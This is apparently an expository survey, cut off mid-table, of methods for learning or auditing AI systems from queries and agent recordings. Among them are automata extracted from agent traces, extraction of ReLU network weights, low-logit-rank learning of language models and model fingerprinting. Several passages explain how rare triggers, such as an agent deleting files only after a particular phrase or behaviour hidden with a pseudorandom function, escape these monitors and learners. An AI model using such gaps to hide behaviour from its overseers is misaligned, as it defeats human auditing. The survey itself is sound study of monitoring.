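In 2026 several groups built state machines from recordings of agents, without making any queries. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as file search or a web browser. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) label each step of a recording as one of a few activities, such as "search" or "edit". Their machine has a starting state and one state for each activity, with an arrow from one activity to another if the second followed the first in the recordings. They drop any arrow that appears only once, unless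 it is the only way out of its state.

On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states and took milliseconds to build. The small size gives little information about the agents, because the number of states is the number of activities plus one.

The machines are good at predicting ordinary behaviour. On five datasets, knowing the current state reduced the average uncertainty about the next activity from 2.44 bits to 0.93. Cho and colleagues found that a table of which activity usually follows which gives almost identical predictions. Combined with details such as message length and error rate in each state, the machines also helped predict which runs would fail. On the dataset where this worked best, a randomly chosen failing run got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time.

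Whether a machine could replay a run at all predicted failure no better than chance. Warning of failure during a run was also difficult. On a set of coding runs, 84% of which failed, a monitor that stopped about a third of the way through scored slightly below what flagging every run would have scored (0.904 against 0.914 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms).

A machine whose states record only the last activity can't check a rule such as "run the tests at some point before submitting". *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) can keep more history because it merges states only when similar behaviour follows them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds statistical tests for whether a fitted model keeps enough history.

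More memory doesn't help with behaviour that never appears in the recordings. Cho and colleagues calculate that if each of 51 arrows appears in at least 1% of runs, 693 independent runs will include them all with 95% probability. By the same formula, arrows that appear in one run in 10,000 would take about 69,000 runs. If an agent deletes files only after reading a particular phrase, and no recorded run contains the phrase, the extracted machine won't include the deletion. Even if the deletion appeared once, the rule for dropping rare arrows would probably remove it. A learner with query access could at least try new inputs.

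Recordings of successful runs can also serve as a standard for judging new ones. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) combines a few successful runs into a graph and treats a step as essential if every path to the end passes through it. Using three successful runs of an agent that operates a computer, the method correctly sorted 25 others into 14 failures and 11 successes. All the runs tested a single software extension, and most of the failures came from not installing it, which is easy to notice. Three runs are also very few for deciding which steps are essential. If 80% of correct runs include some optional step, there is a 51% chance that all three examples include it, and the method could then reject correct runs that leave it out.

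## Learning the function a neural network computes

Finite-state machines suit models that read symbols from a small alphabet. Many neural networks instead take a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and return a number. A single numerical input has infinitely many possible values, so the learner again must assume something about the function. One widely used kind of network computes a function made of straight pieces, and a few queries on one piece determine that entire piece.

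### ReLU units

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a constant called the bias. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A network with one hidden layer adds or subtracts the outputs of k such units:

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x-b_i),\qquad s_i=\pm 1,$$

where x is the list of d inputs, w_i holds the weights of the i-th unit, b_i is its bias and w_i·x is the weighted sum. In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next.

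At any input, each unit is either on or off. While no unit switches, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its graph is straight. The slope changes only where a unit switches. In a network with one hidden layer, the change in slope equals the weights of the unit that switched, apart from the sign. A learner who measures the slope on both sides of such a point therefore learns about one unit.

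### One unit with one input

Suppose the model is f(x) = 3 max(0, x − 2). The learner knows that it has the form a·max(0, x − b), with a positive and b between −10 and 10, but doesn't know a or b. Any input above 10 is also above b, so the output there is a(x − b). The learner tries 11 and 12 and gets 27 and 30. The slope is 3, so a = 3. Solving 3(11 − b) = 27 gives b = 2, so two queries are enough to determine the output on every input.

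The limit on b is essential because without it, a learner who has seen only zeros can't rule out a bend beyond the largest input tried. The calculation also needs precise outputs. If the model rounded to the nearest ten, both queries would return 30 and the slope would appear to be zero. Spacing the queries further apart would fix this for a single unit, but a larger network could have another bend between them.

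The two queries determine the function but not the model's weights. The same function can be written as max(0, 3x − 6) or as 3x − 6 + 3 max(0, 2 − x), where the unit is on for low inputs instead of high ones. These versions give the same output for every input, so no query can distinguish them.

### Any network with one hidden layer

Units can also cancel one another out. The function

$$\max(0,x-2)+\max(0,x-2.01)-2\max(0,x-2.005)$$

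is zero everywhere except between 2 and 2.01, where it rises to 0.005 and falls back. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, use bumps like this to show why bisection fails. Both the output and the slope are zero almost everywhere, so a query that misses the bump gives no hint of which way to go. If a bump of this width could be anywhere between −10 and 10, the learner needs about 2,000 queries to be sure of hitting it. This is the single-exception problem again, with a narrow interval in place of a single input.

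Their theorem allows for such bumps by accepting a small average error. It assumes that:

- the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, as in the formula above
- the length of each unit's list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most R, and each bias is at most B
- the learner can query any input and receives the exact output.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then finds a network F′ whose average squared error, (F(x) − F′(x))², is at most ε. The average is over Gaussian inputs, where each of the d numbers is drawn independently from the standard bell curve. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The theorem allows units to be similar or identical, and there can be more units than numbers in the input. When several units are nearly identical, the proof shows that a much smaller group can replace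 them.

A learner who misses the bump above and answers "always zero" has an average squared error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the miss hardly matters. Multiplying the function by 1,000 raises that error to 0.0045 but makes the bump no easier to find. The number of queries therefore has to depend on R, the limit on the weights.

Averaging over Gaussian inputs can also hide large errors on rare inputs. The function 3 max(0, x − 6) is zero on all but about one Gaussian input in a billion. Always predicting zero gives an average squared error below 10⁻⁹, even though the true output at x = 100 is 282.

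### Random examples and noisy outputs

Whether a learner can choose its inputs greatly affects what it can do efficiently. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) settled a longstanding question about learners that receive only random Gaussian examples. It showed that these learners can learn any sum of ReLU units in polynomial time if the units have no biases and the network only adds their outputs. The graph of such a sum only bends upwards, so it can't contain a bump.

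If the network also subtracts some outputs, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists. If the units have biases too, Diakonikolas and colleagues report cryptographic evidence that no such method exists when the outputs contain a little random noise. Without noise, the 2021 query algorithm handles both biases and subtraction.

Noise can also make queries less useful. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) considers a single unit when the outputs need not match any unit exactly. The learner has to get within a constant multiple of the best possible error, plus ε. For weights of length 1 and a known bias, this takes about

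$$\min(1/p,\;1/\varepsilon)+d$$

queries, leaving out logarithmic factors, where p is the share of Gaussian inputs that switch the unit on. For a bias of 2, p is 2.3% and 1/p is about 44. The earlier trick of querying far out, where the unit must be on, no longer works. Gaussian inputs almost never fall there, so the outputs could be nonsense without affecting the average error.

### Exact recovery in general position

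A learner can do better than a small average error if the network has no bumps or near-duplicate units. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, assume that the network is in general position, or roughly, that nothing lines up by coincidence. Along each input axis, for example, the bends must be at least a distance δ apart (δ is not a probability of failure here), and no two straight pieces may follow the same formula. The bump breaks the second condition because the function is zero on both sides of it.

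Under these conditions bisection works. If the formulas at two points differ, there must be a bend between them, and if they match, there is none. For a network with one hidden layer of k units and d inputs, the learner finds a network that agrees with the model on every input, using

$$O(k\log(1/\delta)+kd)$$

queries. With 100 inputs, 50 units and δ equal to one in a billion, the formula gives about 6,500 before the unknown constant. The network itself has about 5,100 weights and biases, so the number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of unknowns.

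Almost every choice of weights satisfies the assumption for some δ. Daniely and Granot also show that adding a random number between −2^(−d) and 2^(−d) to each weight almost always makes δ large enough for the method to run in polynomial time. But a developer can violate the assumption by copying a unit or designing several units to cancel each other out.

The result also extends to many networks with two hidden layers, which the paper calls depth three, and the number of queries is still polynomial. The first hidden layer can't have more units than there are inputs, and the network's output must change whenever the output of any first-layer unit does. The second condition holds for most choices of weights if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first. With 100 inputs, a network with 50 units in the first hidden layer and 175 in the second would usually qualify.

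### Deeper networks and attention

Guarantees for deeper networks require much stronger assumptions. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ReLU with a unit that raises its total to an even power of at least four. It also requires non-negative weights after the first layer, layers that are each narrower than the one before, and conditions that keep units from being too similar. A learner can then recover all the weights of an L-layer network to any chosen accuracy, using a number of queries that grows as d^(L² + O(L)), where d is the number of inputs.

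For a network with five layers and fourth powers, treating it as an arbitrary polynomial would take on the order of d^256 queries, where d is the number of inputs. The new exponent is far smaller, at 25 plus some multiple of five, but even with only ten inputs, 10^25 queries would be too many to make.

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence, is easier to learn. A single attention head computes a weighted average of one number per position. A d × d matrix W determines the weights, and a list v of d numbers determines what the head averages. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that d queries of length one reveal v, because with only one position there is nothing to average. Another d² queries of length two reveal W. For d = 100, the total is 10,100 queries.

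With several heads, the weights are no longer always recoverable. If two heads have the same W, the output depends only on the sum of their v's, and no query can separate them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, therefore merge such heads and drop any that cancel out. With H heads left, and H known, the learner recovers them all with exactly

$$4Hd^2-2H+1$$

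queries, or 319,985 for eight heads and d = 100.

Both results assume that the learner can submit any list of numbers at each position and see the output exactly. Chatbot users can only choose tokens, and real outputs are rounded. Kim and Kim show that for some pairs of heads, recovering the weights can magnify a small error in the outputs by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Networks that no efficient learner can predict

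The positive results can't extend to every deep network, assuming that some standard cryptography is secure. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions f_s, one for each secret key s. Each f_s takes a string of bits and returns one bit, and anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Someone without the key can query an unknown function on inputs of their choice, but no polynomial-time method lets them tell noticeably better than by guessing whether it is f_s for a random key or a function whose every output came from a coin toss.

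Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, use such functions to show that some ReLU networks are infeasible to learn even with chosen queries. The core of the argument, which goes back to Valiant's 1984 paper, has five steps:

1. Pseudorandom functions exist. Nobody has proved this, but it follows from either of two widely believed assumptions, known as decisional Diffie–Hellman and learning with errors.
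2. ReLU networks can compute them. Some proposed pseudorandom functions need only a few layers of simple logic gates, and a few ReLU units can do the work of each gate.
3. Suppose an efficient learner could query such a network and then predict its output on a new random input noticeably better than by tossing a coin.
4. On a truly random function, the same learner would do no better than a coin toss, because the answers to its queries contain no information about any other input.
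5. Anyone could therefore tell the two kinds of function apart by running the learner and checking its predictions. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such learner exists.

A ReLU network accepts any numbers, so a learner might still gain extra information by querying inputs that don't correspond to bits and measuring slopes there. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues adapt a construction by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi that adds two layers to the network. These layers reduce each input to its sign, and they set the network's output to zero when any input is too close to zero for them to determine its sign reliably. Anyone who knows the pseudorandom function's output on the signs can calculate the network's output, so querying other numbers reveals nothing more.

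The result applies to networks with six hidden layers under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, and to networks with some fixed number of layers under the other assumption. In both cases, no efficient learner can guarantee an average squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs.

As with Boolean circuits, the obstacle is computation, not the number of queries. If the key has 128 bits and any two keys give functions that agree on about half of all inputs, the answers to 200 random queries almost certainly identify the key. Finding it by trial and error could still take ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second.

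The result is also about the worst case. Some networks of this depth are infeasible to learn, but trained networks may not be among them. Ordinary training couldn't teach a network a pseudorandom function from examples alone, because training is itself an efficient learning method. Someone with the key would have to set the weights directly, as a developer who wanted to hide a behaviour might do. Trained networks could still be hard to learn, since they may fall outside all the classes with positive guarantees.

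The table compares what efficient learners can do with the two kinds of access. "Infeasible" means in the worst case and under cryptographic assumptions.

| ReLU network | Random Gaussian examples | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, outputs only added, no biases | Feasible | Feasible |
| One hidden layer, some outputs subtracted, no biases | Unknown | Feasible |
| One hidden layer, some outputs subtracted, with biases | Infeasible with slight noise | Feasible with exact outputs |
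| Two hidden layers | Infeasible | Feasible in general position, with extra conditions |
| Six hidden layers | Infeasible | Infeasible |

Chen and colleagues expected the gap between one and six layers to be hard to close, because it depends on how few layers of gates a pseudorandom function needs, a longstanding open question about circuits.

### Learning from class labels alone

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", with no score. Suppose the learner can see only whether 3 max(0, x − 2) is above 6. The answer changes at x = 4, and bisecting the range from −10 to 10 locates this point to within 0.00002 in 20 queries. But max(0, x + 2) and 6 max(0, x − 3) also pass 6 at x = 4, so the learner can't determine the slope from the labels.

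When a network has more than one input, the boundary between two labels is a line or surface that bends wherever a unit switches on or off, and its shape contains information about the weights. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors argued that a learner who sees only labels can recover a deep ReLU network with a number of queries polynomial in the numbers of units and layers. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) points out that their argument assumes each unit switches often enough for the learner to observe it.

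Some units never switch. Suppose a unit in the second layer computes max(0, h + 2), where h is the output of a first-layer ReLU. Since h is never negative, the unit is always on. Other units switch only on very rare inputs. Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer to classify images of handwritten digits or clothing, then fed them Gaussian inputs. In each layer, they looked for the units that were least often on and those that were least often off. The probabilities of these rare states fell exponentially with depth.

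The 2025 method found useful bends for a unit roughly in proportion to the chance that two random inputs put the unit in different states. If a unit is off on one input in a million, that chance is about two in a million, so the learner needs around 500,000 pairs of inputs to find one that switches the unit. If the rarest state became ten times rarer with each layer, a unit five layers deeper would take 50 billion pairs.

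Leaving out a unit that is always off does no harm because it contributes nothing, but a unit that is always on affects everything after it. In one case, failing to recover an always-on unit in the ninth layer caused an error in the estimated weights of the tenth layer, which more data reduced only up to a point.

In the same paper, Ito and colleagues propose a way around the problem. Instead of waiting for a rare switch, they assume that it won't happen. A unit that is always on behaves like a plain weighted sum, and the learner can infer the combined effect of such units from the next layer. The resulting copy doesn't have the original weights, but it gives the same outputs as long as these units stay in their usual states. If there are n units that are almost always on and m that are almost always off, and each leaves its usual state on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is right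 with probability at least

$$1-(n+m)\varepsilon.$$

For 50 such units and ε of one in a million, this is 99.995%. The copy errs only on inputs that switch one of those units, so it could miss a behaviour that depends on a rare switch.

The exponential growth was measured on small image classifiers with one family of methods, so a different method might avoid it. Both the original method and the new one also assume calculations precise enough to locate bends without error. In practice, rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and Ito and colleagues leave open whether either method would still work reliably.

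## Learning a language model's output distribution

A copy of a language model only has to generate the same text with the same probabilities. A learner can therefore ignore the model's weights and architecture and treat it as a probability distribution over strings of T tokens. There are too many strings to study one by one, so the learner needs some regularity that relates their probabilities. Most of the recent theory assumes that the distribution has low rank.

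### Histories, continuations and rank

Splitting every string after its first t tokens gives a history h and a continuation f. These define a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, where each entry is the probability Pr[f | h] that the model continues h with f. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to produce all the others by scaling and adding. The distribution's rank, S, is the largest rank this matrix has for any choice of t.

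Suppose a model secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it four times, writing "a" for heads and "b" for tails. The first coin lands heads 75% of the time and the second 25%. If the cut comes after two letters, the matrix is:

| History | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1125 |
| ab | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| ba | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
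| bb | 0.1125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5125 |

Each of the two middle rows is the average of the top and bottom rows, so the rank is two. If the model wrote 40 letters instead of four, the matrix for a cut in the middle would have more than a million rows and a million columns, but its rank would still be two.

The coin is a hidden state, and this model is a very simple hidden Markov model. In general the state can change at random after each token. If there are S states, then

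$$\Pr[f\mid h]=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Pr[\text{state } s\mid h]\;\Pr[f\mid \text{state } s].$$

Every row is a weighted average of the same S lists of probabilities, one for each state, so the rank is at most S.

L* uses a table with the same layout, but its table for a machine with n states has at most n different rows. In the table for a low-rank distribution, all the rows can be different, as long as each is a linear combination of the same few rows.

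### Why random samples are not enough

A distribution can have rank two and still be infeasible to learn from random samples. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then one more bit, which is 1 if a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The model flips this last bit one time in ten. Computer scientists call this a noisy parity. The probabilities of later bits depend only on whether the secret positions so far contain an odd or even number of 1s, so the matrix has only two different rows.

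A few hundred samples contain enough information to identify the secret subset. But there are 2^100 possible subsets, and a guess that is wrong about a single position predicts the last bit no better than chance, so the learner can't tell when a guess is close. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists, and some cryptography depends on that assumption.

The problem becomes easy with conditional queries, in which the learner chooses a prefix and the model continues it. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of access for learning such distributions. The learner submits a 100-bit prefix containing a single 1 and reads the next bit. Without noise, that bit would be 1 exactly when the position of the 1 is in the secret subset. Repeating the query 15 times for each position and taking the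 majority answer uses 1,500 queries and finds the whole subset with a probability above 99%.

### Learning any low-rank distribution

That trick works only for parities. Kakade and colleagues found a method that learns every low-rank distribution if the learner can see exact conditional probabilities. If the learner sees only random continuations, the method also depends on what they call the distribution's fidelity, a property related to the singular values of its matrices, and the number of queries is polynomial in 1/fidelity. Noisy parities have high enough fidelity for this method, as do the hidden Markov models that earlier methods could learn. Some other hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and nobody knew whether those were hard for every method or only for this one.

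Liu and Moitra showed that the need for fidelity came from the earlier method. They proved that, without assuming fidelity, a learner can get within total variation distance η of any distribution of rank S with probability at least 1 − η. The number of conditional queries and the computing time are both polynomial in S, the sequence length T, 1/η and the vocabulary size. The learner can then generate any amount of text without querying the original model again.

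For each position t, the learner stores at most S basis histories, whose rows can be combined to give nearly all the others without large coefficients. In the coin example, "aa" and "bb" would do for t = 2. To generate text, the learner keeps track of how to write the current history in terms of the basis:

1. Suppose the text so far is "ab". Its row is half the "aa" row plus half the "bb" row.
2. The next letter is "a" with probability 0.7 after "aa" and 0.3 after "bb", so after "ab" the probability is 0.5.
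3. Suppose the learner draws an "a". Histories that made "a" more likely now count for more, and the row for "aba" is 0.7 times the "aaa" row plus 0.3 times the "bba" row.
4. The learner rewrites this in terms of the basis histories for t = 3 and returns to step 2.

The rows are far too long to store, so the learner works with a random selection of columns. The harder problem is that the learner can only estimate the probabilities, and step 4 can magnify the errors in those estimates. An error of one in a million that doubled with every token would exceed 1 after 20 tokens.

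Liu and Moitra prevent this by correcting the estimate at each step. The true row is, at least approximately, a combination of basis rows with moderate coefficients, so the learner replaces its estimate with the nearest such combination. With an ordinary measure of distance, this can double the error. Liu and Moitra instead use KL divergence, which is roughly how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and the correction then never increases the error. As a result, errors add up over the length of the text instead of multiplying.

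### From probabilities to logits

Real language models don't have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that if one samples histories from a modern model, hardly any continuation is plausible after more than one of them. The rows therefore barely overlap, so none is a combination of the others.

This measure can fail badly even on a simple task such as copying. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. Each of the 2^20 possible histories has its own continuation, so the rank is 1,048,576.

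The solution is to use logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The centred logit of a token is its log probability minus the average log probability over the vocabulary. The logit matrix again has a row for each history h, but it has a column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. Each entry is the centred logit of z after h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if no such matrix has a rank above d. A model with logit rank 21 can copy 20 bits to any desired accuracy.

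An equivalent definition is that such a model could generate text by keeping a list of d numbers. At each step, it would multiply the list by a matrix that depends on the latest token and the position, then compute the next logits as weighted sums of the list. For copying, 20 of the numbers store the bits and the last is always 1.

### The measured rank of real models

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the same three researchers measured logit matrices for five open models: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which isn't a transformer. The names give parameter counts in billions. The main experiments used about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, each at most 200 characters long. The full matrix would have had around 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to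 follow each future, which left about 5 billion entries.

None of these matrices has exactly low rank. How well a low-rank matrix can approximate them depends on their singular values, which measure how much each successive direction contributes to the matrix. The best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest singular values. In the trained models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 0.5 in most cases and 0.536 for OLMo-7b. In OLMo-1b before any training, α was 0.374.

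If the exponent is above 0.5, the rank needed for a given relative error stays bounded as the matrix grows, but if it is below 0.5, keeping the error small requires a rank that grows in proportion to the matrix's size. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in smaller pieces of each matrix, so they expect it to hold for matrices far too large to compute.

That extrapolation is fragile because 0.536 is only just above the threshold of 0.5, and the researchers note that the fitted exponent tends to drop slightly as the matrix grows. Even if the exponent stays at 0.536, the fixed number can be very large. For a very large matrix, the relative error falls as r^(0.5−α), or r^(−0.036), so halving the error requires multiplying the rank by more than 200 million.

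### Replying to a prompt by way of other prompts

Low rank has a strange, directly testable consequence. If the row for one prompt is a combination of the rows for other prompts, the same combination of the model's outputs on those prompts should give its reply to the first.

Golowich and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1b with 50 target prompts from Wikipedia. They took 40,000 other fragments as histories and used 10,000 futures to find the coefficients that best reproduced each target's row. To generate each token of a reply, they appended the reply so far to each of the 40,000 histories, combined the resulting logits using those coefficients, and sampled from the result. They generated five 15-token replies to each prompt.

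One prompt described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and ended "The station is". The combination continued "owned by KFBL Radio and is currently simulcasting KXLP". The researchers then shuffled the tokens among all the histories, and among all the futures, so that both were nonsense. After the shuffle, one continuation of the same prompt was "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio and is maintained by Educational Insights".

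The predictions were less accurate with nonsense than with real text, as measured by KL divergence from the model's true next-token probabilities. In both cases they were more accurate than three alternatives: OLMo-1b restricted to the last five tokens, an earlier training checkpoint of OLMo-1b, and a version of the method that fitted the coefficients using only the first token after each prompt. That last version started well but soon became inaccurate, which shows that the longer futures matter.

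This is good evidence that the structure is real, but predicting a model this way takes many queries. Finding the coefficients took 10,000 queries that began with the target prompt, as well as 400 million combinations of other histories and futures. Each new token then took another 40,000 queries. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a different model might supply the coefficients, which would avoid querying the target prompt, but they leave this to future work.

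### A learner for approximately low logit rank

Noisy parities also have logit rank two, so random samples are no more useful here than before. The learner needs logit queries, which return the logits of every next token after any chosen prefix. Golowich and colleagues showed in the first paper that a learner can use these queries to efficiently approximate any model whose logit rank is exactly d. The second paper extends this result to models whose logit rank is only approximately d.

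A model has ε₀-approximate logit rank d if, for every place to cut the text into a history and a future, some matrix of rank d differs from the true logits by at most ε₀ on average. The average is taken over histories and futures drawn independently from the model's own text, with the last token of each history replaced by a random one, and over random next tokens.

The method of Liu and Moitra doesn't carry over, partly because differences that matter for logits can be undetectable in samples. Suppose two tokens have scores of 40 and 0 after one history, and 40 and 20 after another. The model picks the first token practically every time after both histories, so no feasible number of samples would distinguish the two histories. But if a combination divides the scores by 40, the probability of the first token becomes 73% after the first history and 62% after the second.

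The learner therefore chooses futures as the need for them becomes apparent:

1. For each position, the learner starts with a few futures and selects basis histories from sampled text.
2. The learner draws new texts from the model and tries to reproduce their logits as combinations of the basis rows, choosing the coefficients for all positions together so that they stay small.
3. If the result is wrong on some future, the learner adds that future to the list and starts again.
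4. If no test fails, the learner stops.

Each failure reveals a direction that the existing futures did not cover. A matrix of rank d has only d independent directions, so there are at most about d failures per position, up to logarithmic factors.

Golowich and colleagues prove that this learner gets within total variation distance ε of the model, with high probability, using

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{T^{13}\,d^{4}\,V^{4}}{\varepsilon^{4}}\right)$$

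logit queries, where V is the size of the vocabulary and the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The computing time is polynomial in this number. The approximation also has to be good enough. Again leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem requires

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \left(T^{31}\,d^{9.5}\,V^{4}\,\varepsilon_0\right)^{1/9}.$$

### Does the theorem cover modern language models?

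The paper describes its result as the first complete learning guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models. Low-rank structure seems to describe these models much better than hidden Markov models do, but the theorem doesn't yet give a usable guarantee for any model the researchers measured.

For T = 20, d = 500, a vocabulary of 100,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10^51 queries. This is a tiny fraction of the 10^100 possible strings, but still far too many queries for anyone to make. For very small models, the formula gives more queries than brute force needs. With two tokens, strings of length ten and logit rank two, it gives about 3 × 10^19 queries, although a learner could query all 1,023 possible prefixes instead. These figures are upper bounds, so the method could need far fewer queries in practice.

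The condition on ε₀ is a more serious obstacle. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the theorem is only informative if ε₀ is below 1/(T^31 d^9.5 V^4), which is about 10^(−86) for the same numbers. To see how ε₀ behaves in a real model, the researchers built a logit matrix for OLMo2-1b from 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, sampled from the model. As they raised the rank d from 5 to 500, the average error fell roughly as d^(−0.1). At that rate, reducing the error by a factor of ten would require multiplying the rank by ten billion.

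Choosing a higher rank doesn't help, because d^9.5 grows much faster than the error shrinks. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the two exponents. They say some polynomial dependence on the length and the vocabulary is unavoidable, but they don't know whether the condition has to depend on d at all.

The algorithm can still be useful where the theorem gives no guarantee. A simplified version, run on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, produced a model of rank 4,000. One of the learned model's stories began with "a big house, where a family lived in the house".

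The measurements also cover only models with up to 7 billion parameters and histories of up to a few dozen tokens, a tiny fraction of the length current models accept. Using 50 tokens per future could have biased the results too, since a name mentioned only in the history would often be missing from the 50. Golowich and colleagues checked this with 200 tokens, and then with 50 random ones, and found similar structure.

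The newest commercial models mostly don't reveal logits. A learner can estimate them from repeated samples, but this takes on the order of e^(2λ)V/ε² samples for each logit query, where ε is now the accuracy of the estimate and λ is the size of the largest centred logit. For λ = 10, V = 100,000 and an accuracy of 0.1, that is about 5 × 10^15 samples. A very high temperature setting would flatten the probabilities and avoid the exponential growth in samples, but users can't change the temperature on several of the newest models. It is not known whether conditional samples alone are enough for a polynomial-time learner. A proof that they are would also settle an open problem about learning Boolean functions from queries.

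### What an average leaves out

Like PAC guarantees, even a practical version of the theorem would allow large errors on rare continuations. If a trigger phrase appears in one in a million of the texts a model writes, a low-rank matrix could be wrong by 10 on every logit after the phrase, and this would add only 0.00001 to the average error.

The same goes for prompts that users might write but the model itself would hardly ever produce. The learner is unlikely to submit such prompts by accident, because the proof depends on avoiding them. Liu and Moitra's method may query some strings exponentially more often than the model would write them. This is harmless if the rank is exactly low, but if it is low only on average, the logits on those strings could be anything. Golowich and colleagues therefore designed their learner so that every query joins pieces of two texts sampled from the model,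 with at most one arbitrary token between them. The learner never submits the trigger unless it appears in the sampled text or forms at a join.

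## Predicting a model from a few queries when similar models are known

Researchers have already tested hundreds of language models, so someone who wants to predict a new one can usually draw on those results. If the new model resembles some of the tested models, a few queries may be enough to identify which ones, and the researcher can then predict the rest of its behaviour from their results. This can take far fewer queries than the worst case for a large class of candidate models, but only if the new model does behave like the ones already tested.

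### Eight known models and six questions

Suppose researchers have recorded the answers of eight models to thousands of yes/no questions, and a vendor sells access to one of the eight without saying which. Six of the questions are:

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
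| D | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| E | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| F | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| G | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| H | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

Q1, Q2 and Q3 each halve the remaining candidates, so three answers identify the model, and the learner can look up its answers to all the other questions. Q4, Q5 and Q6 narrow the candidates much less. Every model answers Q4 the same way, Q5 separates A to D from E to G, and Q6 only separates H from the rest. The learner is left with A to D, E to G, or H alone. If all eight models are equally likely, its best guess is right three times in eight.

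### Identifying real models from one-word answers

Real models can answer the same question differently each time, so the learner has to compare answer frequencies. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models up to 96 questions such as "Name a color", usually eight times each, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unlabelled model, the method uses these counts to estimate how probable its answers would be from each of the 94 models, then picks the model for which they are most probable. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

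Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed by about a third. Ten random questions, each asked twice, identified 67.5% of models, while ten selected ones identified 81.1%. It took 15 random questions to match that. Parikh tuned the selection to these 94 models and expects it to help less with other models.

Parikh then checked 96 services that sell access to open models. Of these, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer, and one that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be serving Google's Gemma 4. The audit cost $7.20. *DistDNA* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a different method, which identified 106 services about 98% of the time from 20 prompts with four answers each.

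### Follow-up questions as features

Even when users know which model they have, they may want to know which of its answers to trust. Sam and colleagues predict this from the model's record on earlier questions:

1. The learner asks the model a question and records its answer.
2. The learner adds a follow-up question, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and records the probability that the model says yes. Repeating this with about 50 different follow-ups gives about 50 numbers.
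3. A linear predictor gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the original answer is correct. Its weights come from 1,000 to 5,000 earlier questions, in most cases, for which the learner knows whether the model was right.

The predictor can work even when the replies are false. One of the follow-ups is "Can you create images?", which has nothing to do with whether an answer about history is correct. Unrelated sentences, including one about winds in an ancient forest, also gave useful numbers, though these were generally less useful.

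The table shows how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The white-box column gives the result for the better of two linear predictors, one using the model's last hidden state and the other using its scores for every possible next token. Each range covers either Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters or GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

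| Benchmark | Llama 3, follow-ups | Llama 3, white-box | GPT, follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.95–0.96 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.68 |
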